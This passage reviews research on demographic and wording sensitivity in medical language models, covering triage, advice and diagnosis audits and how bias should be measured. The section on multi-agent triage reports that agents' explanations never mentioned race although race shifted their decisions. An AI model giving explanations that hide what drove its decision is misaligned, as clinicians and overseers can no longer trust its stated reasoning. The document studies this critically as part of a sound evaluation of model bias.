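A tester who looks only at how much the answers change can miss a bias, even with a perfect paraphrase baseline. A gender swap and a paraphrase can have the same flip rate even if the paraphrase's changes are split equally between more care and less, while the swap's changes mostly mean less care for women. The five measures in the MedPerturb reanalysis would not necessarily detect this bias, because none of them measures whether the changes favour men or women.

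Yang and colleagues test for direction with a regression that estimates how far, and which way, a change moves the model's answer. They used it on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Rewriting a man as a woman lowered the log-odds that the model Qwen3-32B would answer "professor" by about half a unit. The effect was highly consistent, but the flip rate after the gender swap was only 0.7 points above the baseline, because the log-odds were usually too far from zero for a half-unit shift to change the answer.

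They did not run this test on the MedPerturb messages, but another of their reanalyses suggests it would be worth doing. On 70 non-medical decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, describing the person as black instead of white raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of saying yes by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the measures was significant against the paraphrase baseline, but all of them ignored whether answers moved toward yes or toward no. If paraphrases moved answers about equally in both directions, the average shift might still be a real effect of race. The published results don't include the average shift caused by paraphrases.

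The reanalysis found no evidence that gender edits change these two models' advice more than other edits do, but this does not show that the models ignore gender.

### Ten physicians and five models

In September 2026 the MIT group published a much larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases. It used the same kinds of gender and tone edits, but this time GPT-4o made them, and the tone edits were milder, adding at most one or two words per sentence. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience replaced the students and supplied 7,356 annotations, each covering all three questions. Five models answered the same questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the recommendation of at least two of the three physicians who read the original.

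On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. With colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, fell by 15.9 points from 89.9%. The physicians' accuracy fell by about 5 points on the same messages, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. Part of the physicians' drop is an artefact, because each physician who read an original also helped to decide its correct answer, which raised their score on the originals, while other physicians read the edited version.

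The edits might have changed the medical content, which could justify different advice. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the three questions.

| Model | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful | Uncertain |
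|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

The physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points on average, but this is weak evidence about their stability because the team chose the cases based on the physicians' agreement. The models' drops in accuracy are more informative because the models' answers played no part in that choice. Average accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 points for Qwen, on cases where most physicians saw no reason to change the recommendation.

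In one such failure, a cancer patient has had difficulty and pain swallowing for a week and asks whether it is a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient has "some" difficulty swallowing and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and further tests or a referral for both versions, but four of the five models recommended neither for the uncertain one.

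This is good evidence that the models are less stable than physicians, and it partly addresses the worry that rewriting changed the messages' meaning. It does not prove that the meaning stayed the same because, as Gourabathina and colleagues point out, two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation and still differ clinically.

The study does not answer the objection about gender, because it has no paraphrase baseline. When DeepSeek was asked whether the patient should come in, its accuracy on the stable cases fell from 83.9% to 60.8% after a gender swap. The meaning of a few pronouns is very unlikely to explain that drop on its own. The model also lost about the same amount, on average, with every other edit, which points to a common cause. It may be unstable under any rewording, or GPT-4o may have introduced other small changes whenever it edited a text, which the unedited originals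 lacked. Asking GPT-4o to reword each message without changing gender or tone would have measured both effects together.

### A check on direction

The study does contain data that can help to separate gender from wording. Its appendix compares each model's accuracy on patients who were originally women with its accuracy on patients who were originally men, before and after the swap. Let $c$ be the part of the gap that comes from the cases themselves, since the women and men had different complaints, and let $g$ be the effect of describing a patient as a woman. Then

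$$\text{gap before} = c + g, \qquad \text{gap after} = c - g, \qquad g = \frac{\text{gap before} - \text{gap after}}{2}$$

If the swap's rewording lowers accuracy equally in both directions, its effect cancels out. On the question of a visit, MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for the original women than for the original men. After the swap, when those women were described as men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate for them. So $c$, the part of the gap due to the cases, is −7.0 points, and $g$, the part due to the stated gender, is −1.5. Most of the apparent disadvantage for women therefore comes from their cases.

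On that question, $g$ is between −1.2 and −1.6 for four of the five models and slightly positive for DeepSeek. On tests and referrals, it is positive for four of the five and negative for Qwen. The published gaps have margins of 2 to 6 points, so effects this small could well be due to chance. They also don't consistently favour men. A bias of 10 points would probably have shown up, but one of 1 or 2 points remains possible.

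### Reading a raw flip rate

Purkayastha and colleagues found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed when exam questions had demographic prefixes. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race or sex, because the models ran at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. The paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the same unprefixed question was asked twice, although the researchers ran each question ten times and could have calculated this. They also didn't measure how often paraphrasing alone changed answers. In the MedQA test by Yang and colleagues, paraphrasing a single sentence changed 6% to 14% of answers, although with other models and other questions.

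The prefix also gave an age, which the program set to 45 if the question didn't open with the patient's age in the expected form. One question then began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", and went on to describe the woman's double vision. MedGemma changed its answer for the white man and for all three women, but not for the black or Hispanic man. Because the text contradicts itself, these changes aren't good evidence of a racial pattern. Another question was about the statistics of a study and had no patient.

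Comparing the prefixed versions with each other would be more informative than comparing them with the original. "A 45-year-old white male" and "a 45-year-old black male" cause the same confusion about age, so a consistent difference between them is more likely to come from race.

The paper's overall rate of 20.3% is also inconsistent with its rates for the six models, which range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. All six models answered the same number of questions, so an overall rate calculated the same way would equal that average. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The study shows that prefixes can disturb these models, but neither the 20.3% nor the 36% measures demographic bias.

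### Why instability matters even without bias

These studies give strong evidence that answers are unstable in general, but only weak evidence of a specific reaction to gender. Removing gender from messages in which it has no medical relevance could fix a gender-specific problem, but the removal is itself an edit. In *The Medium is the Message*, it changed about as many answers on managing at home as swapping gender did, and with Qwen in the 2026 study, it did slightly more damage than the swap. A developer who wants stable advice would do better to test many wordings of the same message, and perhaps to have the system answer several of them and flag disagreements for a doctor.

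Sensitivity to wording is a safety problem even if it affects all patients equally, because patients cannot know which wording will get the right advice. Someone who writes "some difficulty swallowing" to avoid making a fuss may be told to wait, when a blunter description of the same symptom would have got them an appointment.

A model's sensitivity to wording may not affect all patients equally. People with limited English probably make more typing and spelling mistakes, and anxious people may hedge more, so the model could give them worse advice. Gourabathina and colleagues chose several edits with such groups in mind. They also found that when extra spaces were added to messages, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men, although the edit had nothing to do with gender. The women and men in that comparison were different patients with different illnesses, so the gap may reflect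 their cases. Messages from real patients in each group would show how much their writing differs.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current systems. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and even the September 2026 study used GPT-4o and models of about that generation. In the MedQA test, the larger model changed its answers about half as often as the smaller one, which suggests that better models may be more stable. But changes of tone affected GPT-4o despite its high accuracy, and the newer models that Purkayastha and colleagues included, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, changed more answers than GPT-4o mini did. Among the more recent models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 gave the same advice in every variant of two emergencies, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Developers can't assume that a new model is free of the problem, and repeating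 these tests with a paraphrase baseline would require few resources.

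## Emergency cases in which only race or social status changes

The gender edits in patients' messages often changed the advice without clearly favouring men or women. A consistent direction is easier to detect in emergency triage, which rates cases on an ordered scale. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for stable patients who probably need no tests or procedures. A tester can add a word about a patient's race or housing and see whether the AI assigns a more or less urgent level.

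### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

Later audits often build on *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. (Omar also led the review of 24 bias studies mentioned earlier.) According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six from each model for each version of a case.

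*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients from marginalised groups, such as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ patients. But the models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients with a high income, Mount Sinai reports.

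The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but accounts of the study differ on the comparison. TechTarget reports it as "than clinically indicated", and Tzortzatou Nanopoulou as "than other groups". In an invented example, doctors think 5 patients in 100 need an assessment. A model recommends one for 25 of the 100 when the case has no label and for 33 when the patient is described as gay. The model refers gay patients 6.6 times as often as doctors think necessary, but only about 1.3 times as often as unlabelled patients. The first ratio includes the model's tendency to over-refer patients in general, so only the second isolates the effect of the label.

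A smaller study that Omar co-wrote makes TechTarget's version more plausible, although it used different cases and models. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases, each with one of 33 labels or with none. Compared with the unlabelled version, the odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for black transgender women, 1.63 times as high for black homeless patients and 1.49 times as high for people on low incomes. If a model recommended an assessment for 30% of unlabelled patients, odds 1.63 times as high would mean about 41%, which is a sizeable increase but far less than sixfold.

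Neither account of the larger study mentions a paraphrase baseline, and Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the wording of their prompts. Part of any difference between labelled and unlabelled cases may therefore come from the added text, as with the demographic prefixes on exam questions. The added text is a poor explanation for the imaging result, which compares cases with different labels.

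### One added phrase

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (October 2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues had ten open models assign an ESI level to each of 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. They then had the models rate versions of each case with one added phrase about the child, the family or the hospital. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar facts unless these directly changed the clinical urgency.

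The team first ran the same cases five times without any added phrase. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer all five times in only 4% of cases. The other nine were consistent in at least 97.8% of cases, so random variation between runs can explain very few of the later changes.

The frequency of those changes varied widely between models. Phrases about race or language changed 19% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B (a small general-purpose model), 53% from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and 72% from MedGemma-27B-Text (a medical model). On a separate set of 245 textbook-style cases, the rate fell to 26% for GPT-OSS-120B but stayed at about 75% for MedGemma.

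The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, as the percentage of children whose level changed when the team added each phrase.

| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
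| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| No emergency visits in six months | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Several visits for similar complaints | 19.3% | 6.0% |

Adding "White" changed 16% of the answers and adding "English" changed 19%, so the contrast within each pair is more informative than the number of changes. "White" and "black" had nearly the same effect. Children who needed an interpreter, lived in a poor area or had no stable home got more urgent levels than their counterparts, largely because the counterparts' levels became less urgent. Mentioning a stable home lowered the urgency for 18% of children and raised it for almost none, as if it were evidence of a milder illness.

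Some of these shifts may be clinically justified. A worry about the child's safety at home raised the level in 33% of cases, and a careful nurse might also raise it for that reason. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes with no clinical justification.

Further training made the answers much more consistent. The team trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases with the urgency levels nurses had assigned, plus a small set of expert-written cases. After that, adding phrases about race or language changed only 4.6% of its answers. To check that the model hadn't just learned to ignore added text, the team also added clinical findings. The model raised the urgency level for every child described as having a seizure on arrival and for 90% of those described as being in severe pain. The AMIE test lacked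 this kind of positive control. The results don't rule out other kinds of bias, because the model may have learned biases from the nurses' decisions.

### Patients who later got worse

Comparing a model's answers with each other can't show which answer was better for the patient, so a team at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real patients whose later condition was known. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, and UT Southwestern announced it in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

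*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Jarrett's team used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where only one in each pair later deteriorated. The team asked several models which patient should go first. With neutral clinical summaries, the models performed well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated. The team then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again, for a total of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail.

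Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused the most consistent harm. It shifted some choices away from the sicker patient in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused the same kind of shift in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Both rates varied a lot between models. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

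Some of these reversals would probably occur with any added text, because a model that is usually right has more correct choices that could change than wrong ones. But the team also compared stigmatising phrases with neutral wording for the same idea, such as describing someone as an established patient with several chronic conditions. The stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Extra text can't explain that difference, although the two phrasings may not have meant exactly the same thing to a doctor.

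The direction of these effects is hard to reconcile with the audit of children's cases. In Jarrett's study, a psychiatric history and frequent visits both lowered a patient's priority, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B a psychiatric history raised urgency and frequent visits made little difference. The studies used different patients, models and phrases, and also different kinds of question. A model that assigns a level to one patient at a time can be cautious with everybody without visibly disadvantaging anyone else, but when it has to choose between two patients, a label that suggests exaggerated complaints may lower that patient's priority. If this explanation is right, audits of single patients will tend to miss the labels that do harm in a crowded waiting room. Testing the same phrases on the same models with both kinds of question would settle whether it is right.

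### Five agents and one changed word

Some developers have several AI agents discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that the group will correct individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also removes differences by race. They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency cases from the MIMIC collection and made five versions of each. Four versions added a single word (Black, White, Hispanic or Asian), so that "a 47-year-old male" became, for example, "a 47-year-old Black male". The fifth had no racial label.

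Five agents, all copies of the same model, each read the case and independently chose an ESI level and decided on blood tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental health referral. In two further rounds, they saw decisions from other agents and could revise their own. The same model, in the role of senior doctor, then read the five final answers and made the decision. Four arrangements determined what the agents saw in the revision rounds. In the first, every agent saw all the others' decisions. In the second, the agents formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' decisions. In the third, they formed a chain and saw only the decisions of the agent before them. In the fourth, everything went through a central agent.

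The team ran each of the 20 combinations of five models and four arrangements three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, versions with black patients received more urgent triage on average than versions with white patients. In the other three, the averages were identical.

One case describes a man who has a fever two days after a medical procedure and once had a sudden cardiac arrest. When the case described him as white, all five agents gave him level 3 in every round. When it described him as black, three agents started at level 2 and two at level 3. After seeing the majority's answers, those two switched to level 2, which became the final decision. A doctor could defend either level. The discussion removed the only two answers that matched the white version, but to someone who read only the black version, it would look like a sensible consensus.

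The evidence that discussion widens the gap is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report that each model has at least one arrangement that widens it. But the gap in the agents' first answers, which they gave before seeing anyone else's, already varied between arrangements. For Mistral, it ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 of a level. The arrangement can't have affected those answers, so the range shows how much the gap varies by chance. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. Discussion evidently didn't remove the gap, but there is little evidence that particular arrangements widened it.

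### Seven patients in a hundred

The largest average gap in the final decisions was 0.069 of a triage level, for Mistral with every agent seeing all the others. Nobody can be 0.069 of a level more urgent, so it helps to look at the counts. Among roughly 360 pairs (120 cases, three runs each), the black version was more urgent in 35 and the white version in 10. If each change was a single level,

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{35 - 10}{360} = 0.069$$

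Out of a hundred patients, about ten would be triaged as more urgent if black, three as more urgent if white, and 87 the same either way. On balance, being black would move seven more patients in a hundred up a level. This is the largest of 20 results, so it is probably partly due to chance. The smallest gap was 0.019, or about two patients in a hundred.

The level changed in 45 pairs, or 12.5%, about as often as harmless rewording changed some models' answers in earlier tests. Wang and colleagues have no paraphrase baseline, so the 12.5% alone can't show that race caused the changes. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because instability alone should have split them roughly evenly. They split 35 to 10, for which McNemar's test gives 13.9, well above the threshold of 3.84. With Llama, the final decision never favoured the white version in any of the four arrangements, where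 the splits were 14 to 0, 16 to 0, 22 to 0 and 18 to 0.

Such figures overstate the certainty, because the three runs of a case are not independent. Llama's 14 changes could have come from as few as five patients, and if each patient's result were equally likely to shift either way, all five would shift the same way about one time in 16. The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests that account for this. The models' results are not independent of each other either, because all the models read the same 120 cases. Even so, five models from different developers all leaned the same way, and random instability gives no reason to expect that.

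"Black" may raise the urgency rating, "White" may lower it, or both. Hispanic versions were rated more urgent than white ones in 19 of the 20 combinations, and Asian versions in 18. The published tables compare each group with the white versions but not with the unlabelled ones. That second comparison would have helped to show which word was responsible.

### How accuracy can stay nearly equal

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with the triage level in the hospital's records, which they used for 60 of the 120 cases. The mean absolute error, the average number of levels between the two, ranged from about 0.7 to 1.0 depending on the combination, and the errors for black and white versions never differed by more than 0.044. They conclude that the models were equally accurate for both groups and that only the care they assigned differed.

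This kind of error does not distinguish levels that are too high from levels that are too low. If the recorded level is 3 and a model assigns level 4 to the white version and level 2 to the black version, both answers are wrong by one level. They get the same accuracy score even though they are two levels apart.

Errors can also cancel out between patients. Let $g$ be the net share of patients who move up one level when the label is black, and let $q$ be the share of those moves that bring the answer closer to the recorded level. The rest take it further away, so

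$$\text{change in average error} = g\,(1 - 2q)$$

If half the moves are improvements, the average error doesn't change, however large $g$ is. When $g$ is 0.069 and four fifths of the moves are improvements, the average error falls by 0.041.

That is close to what happened with Mistral, whose average error was 0.039 lower for the black versions. Most of the models tended to assign too little urgency, so extra urgency often reduced their error. The error was lower for the black versions in 14 of the 20 combinations. Phi-4 was an exception, since its errors were more evenly split between too much and too little urgency, and it was slightly less accurate for the black versions in all four arrangements.

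Accuracy was not quite as equal as the paper implies. The error and the gap are both measured in triage levels, so it is inconsistent to call 0.039 practically nothing and 0.069 a disparity. The accuracy comparison is also less certain, because it uses only 60 cases. Still, the formula shows why a developer shouldn't rely on equal accuracy, since large differences in allocation can produce small differences in accuracy, or none. The AMIE test has the same weakness because the auto-rater judged each management plan without seeing what the same patient would have received under another label.

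### Why removing race at the end did not help

The team tried adding an instruction to the final step to disregard race and other non-clinical attributes, and separately tried giving that step the unlabelled description of the patient. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, and some gaps grew.

The final step received five decisions that the agents had made after reading the word "black", so it could reproduce the difference without the word itself. If all five agents choose level 2, the obvious summary is level 2. In the case of the man with the fever, removing his race at the final step would have had no effect, because all five answers had already changed.

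Reading the agents' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In a separate run, the team asked agents based on two of the models to explain every decision. The final triage level differed between the black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations the agents wrote in those pairs mentioned race.

Warning the agents about bias at the start seemed to make it worse. The team told every agent that language models can rely on stereotypes, and that its decision should be the same for otherwise identical patients from different groups. The gap grew in 17 of 20 combinations, and the average gap for Phi-4 rose from 0.033 to 0.078. Perhaps mentioning race made the models focus on it more, but the experiment didn't test this.

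Wang and colleagues' proposed fix is to give each of the five agents a different version of the same patient's description. Four versions label the patient as white, black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth has no label. The agents discuss the case as before, and the final step uses the unlabelled version. In one published example, the agents began with levels 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4, and after two rounds all five chose level 3.

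The paper reports that this reduced the gap by 67% to 94% when every agent could see all the others. That figure compares the remaining disagreement between the agent that read "black" and the agent that read "white" with the gap in final decisions from the original design, which is a different quantity. In the new design, the patient's actual race can't affect the final decision through the label, because every patient goes through the system in the same five versions. The gap in final decisions is therefore zero by design, even in the chain, where the agents often failed to agree.

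Two simpler methods also reduce it to zero. A developer can remove the race word before any of the five agents reads the case, or run the system on every version of the case and average the decisions. In the team's tests, both methods were about as accurate as the proposed repair.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method would still be useful when a scenario doesn't state a patient's race but other details, such as a name or postcode, might reveal it. A developer would then have to write convincing versions with different names and postcodes, which Wang and colleagues don't test. All these methods also discard race and sex even when they are medically relevant.

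### Is more urgent care a harm or a benefit?

Wang and colleagues call the difference a harm in either direction, although being seen sooner is usually good for a single patient. They reason that emergency departments have limited capacity and that unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks.

The label's effect on waiting times depends on the department's capacity. Suppose 100 black and 100 white patients have the same illnesses, and a system assigns level 2 to 37 of the black patients and 30 of the white ones. If the department can see only 60 patients immediately and takes the 67 in order of arrival, it will see about 33 black patients and 27 white ones. Without the label's effect, it would have seen 30 of each, so about three white patients wait longer because of the label. On a quiet night, the department can see all 67 at once.

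The extra urgency might make up for bias in the other direction in human triage. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong level to about a third of the most serious cases. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get a level that was too low. If nurses made similar mistakes in the records that Wang and colleagues used, some answers that look too urgent for black patients may be right.

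This is a reasonable objection to treating the recorded level as the truth, but a weak defence of the models. The word "black" changes the answer when the model rates two levels about equally likely, and there is no reason to think those are the patients whom nurses underestimate. Such compensation would therefore help some patients unnecessarily and miss others whom nurses had underestimated.

"Misallocation" seems the best word for the overall pattern, because the assigned urgency depends partly on a label instead of on need. Which patients are harmed depends on the model. Llama assigned too little urgency in 53% of the cases with a recorded level, and in about 30% it was at least two levels too low. With a model like that, the black patients who move up often get closer to the right care, and the more serious problem is the white patients who don't move up. Giving both versions the same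 level would make the system consistent, but it would still disagree with the recorded level in more than half of cases.

The type of extra care also matters. A scan may find something or may only expose the patient to radiation. An unneeded mental health assessment could lead a doctor to take a gay man's chest pain less seriously. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) changed patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 cases and gave them to three Chinese models. The models more often recommended sending ethnic minority, poor and uninsured patients to another hospital. A tester who counted these referrals as extra care would conclude that the models favoured these patients, but Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a possible refusal to treat them.

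The evidence for the race gap is also limited. Wang and colleagues' cases came from one emergency department, and every team in the main experiment consisted of five copies of one open model. A mixed team of all five models had a smaller gap, 0.017, and the lowest error of any team, but the researchers tried it in only one arrangement. They also didn't combine race with sex or poverty, although Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that bias in triage can depend on the combination of race and sex. Jarrett's team, who judged models by what happened to real patients, found no consistent harm from race. A useful next test would put the black and white versions of Wang's cases into Jarrett's design and count how many patients of each race waited too long.

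## Diagnoses for which sex or race should change the answer

Most rewrite tests count a system as fair only if it gives the same answer for every version of a patient. That is a reasonable default for triage, because race is a poor guide to how soon a patient needs help. It is less safe for diseases that are much more common in one group. Anorexia nervosa affects far more women than men, and among people in their forties, men have more heart attacks. If a man and a woman describe the same symptoms, a good doctor may rank the possible causes differently, so a tester has to decide which changes in the answer are mistakes.

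### Anorexia in 192 kinds of patient

McCalla and colleagues found that language models nearly always recognised clear cases of anorexia but disagreed about ambiguous ones. In one clear case, the patient skips most meals, counts every calorie and remains afraid of gaining weight despite medical warnings. In the matching ambiguous case, the patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, has withdrawn socially, and denies any preoccupation with food or weight.

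Each description had three wordings, one conversational, one clinical, and one more formal and person-centred. The headers covered all 192 combinations of two sexes, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, two income levels, two levels of English, and urban or non-urban residence. The team tested ten models, a cheaper and a more advanced one from each of five developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4, and told them to reply with a single diagnosis. Random variation was small. When eight of the ten models diagnosed 192 of the patients again at a slightly different randomness setting, 97.5% of the answers matched.

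The table shows how often the models gave the two commonest diagnoses for the ambiguous descriptions.

| Patient | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 16% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The paper gives no depression rate for Asian patients, but the other rates imply about 16%. Limited English made anorexia slightly less likely and depression slightly more likely. Whether patients lived in an urban area made no clear difference.

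The paper's headline result, that black patients were far more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with depression, is true of women but not of men. None of the 720 answers about white women was depression, so white men must have received that diagnosis about half the time to produce the average for white patients. A further analysis in the paper puts the odds for black men at about half those for white men, so roughly a third of black men received it. For the average among black patients to reach 62%, about nine in ten black women must have received it.

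A jump from none to nine in ten is far larger than any effect of race in the triage studies, and it is surprising that a word in the header could cause it in ten models from five developers. McCalla and colleagues have put all 1,152 descriptions online, so anyone building on the result can first check that the clinical text is the same across these groups.

Differences in how common anorexia is cannot justify the results either. A doctor who took sex into account would be more likely to diagnose anorexia in a woman, but the models were less likely to. This may be partly because the models more often gave women a different eating disorder diagnosis. About 45% of the answers for women and 21% of those for men were neither anorexia nor depression, and these include other eating disorders. McCalla and colleagues also suggest that training models to avoid gender stereotypes may have overcorrected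 them, but they did not test this. The models diagnosed anorexia in only 7 of 720 answers about Latino men, which does fit the old stereotype of the typical patient as a thin, white, affluent girl. Many doctors hold this stereotype and have overlooked the illness in other people.

The ambiguous descriptions have no agreed correct answer. For example, someone who loses their appetite after a stressful event and denies worrying about their weight may well be depressed. The study is therefore good evidence of inconsistency, but it can't show which patients got the worse diagnosis.

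McCalla and colleagues note that their design can show that the header changed the diagnosis, but not why. It also can't show how models would behave in a longer conversation or with other disorders. They think asking for a single diagnosis may have exaggerated the differences. If a model rates anorexia and depression as almost equally likely but has to pick one, a slight shift can change the answer. A ranked list would show whether anorexia had dropped to second place or disappeared.

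### Heart attacks in John and Jane

In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) tested three services that the public uses to look up symptoms. Ada asks follow-up questions, Isabel returns a ranked list of diseases, and Docus AI writes a report with a generative model. In March 2026, the researchers entered four cases into each service, once for "John" and once for "Jane", both aged 40–49. Two of the cases described acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart is suddenly blocked. One patient had chest pressure, and the other had fatigue, nausea, breathlessness, and an aching jaw and upper back, but no chest pain.

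| Service | Chest pressure? | John | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | Yes | Heart attack ranked 1st | Ranked 3rd |
| Isabel | No | Ranked 3rd | Ranked 1st |
| Docus AI | Yes | High probability | High probability |
| Docus AI | No | High probability | Moderate probability |
| Ada | Yes | Ranked 1st, 5 in 10 | Ranked 1st, 4 in 10 |
| Ada | No | Ranked 3rd, 6 in 100 | Ranked 5th, 3 in 100 |

Not every difference disadvantaged Jane. In a third case, a blood clot in the lung, Docus AI ranked the correct diagnosis first for her and second for John. Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran every case only once and always entered John first, so some of the differences may be due to chance or to the order.

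The most suspicious result is Docus AI's output for the case without chest pain. John's report described such symptoms as possible "especially in males". Jane's described them as possible "especially in women", but gave her the lower probability. The reports also called immediate medical attention "crucial" for John and prompt evaluation "important" for Jane. A real difference in risk might justify different probabilities, but the explanations about which sex has these symptoms contradict each other.

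Women's symptoms differ somewhat from men's. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women* combined 15 studies of 10,730 people with suspected acute coronary syndrome. The women were 1.4 times as likely as the men to have nausea or vomiting, 1.3 times as likely to have arm pain and 1.13 times as likely to be short of breath. They were also about four years older on average.

Nausea can be more common in women than in men having a heart attack without being stronger evidence of a heart attack in women. The strength of a symptom as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how common it is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it. Suppose nausea occurs in 28% of women and 20% of men who are having a heart attack, and in 14% of women and 10% of men whose symptoms have another cause. The likelihood ratio is then 2 for both sexes.

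Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that people who use a symptom checker want to know their own risk, and that this can't be learned from statistics about how often women lack chest pain. This is true, but a person's risk also depends on how common the disease is among people like them.

A symptom checker can give men and women the same answer and be wrong for both. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* tested checkers using the details of 100 real heart attack patients. On average, the checkers ranked heart attack first for 52% of men with typical symptoms, 31% of men with atypical symptoms and 10% of women with atypical symptoms. Only five women had atypical symptoms, far too few for a firm comparison between the sexes, but even the 31% for men is poor.

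### One finding, two defensible decisions

Bayes' rule shows how prior risk affects a diagnosis:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before the finding} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

In a hypothetical example, 30% of people in group A and 10% of people in group B who have a certain complaint have a disease. A doctor finds a sign of the disease that has a likelihood ratio of 3 in both groups.

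| | Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 30% | 0.43 | 1.29 | 56% |
| **Group B** | 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% |

Suppose the next test is unpleasant and worth doing only if the probability is at least 40%. The doctor should then test the patient from group A and not the one from group B, even though they have the same complaint and sign. A system that ignored the group would use the average prior of 20% (if the groups are equally large), arrive at 43%, and recommend testing both. An invariance test would give that system a better score, although it sends people from group B for a test they probably don't need.

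The doctor applies the same threshold to everybody, and Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that recommendations for urgent care should depend on absolute risk. For a suspected heart attack, the threshold would be much lower than 40%, because a missed case can be fatal and an ECG is harmless. With a threshold of 5%, both patients need the test. Even a patient with a prior of 2% would need it, because the probability would rise to almost 6%. A difference in prior risk can therefore justify a different order on the list of diagnoses much more often than it can justify a difference in urgency.

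### When the records missed the cases

The calculation is accurate only if the priors are, and these usually come from records of past diagnoses. Suppose the disease is actually just as common in group B, at 30%, but doctors have recognised only a third of the cases there. The recorded rate is then 10%, and the system calculates a probability of 25% for a patient whose real probability is 56%.

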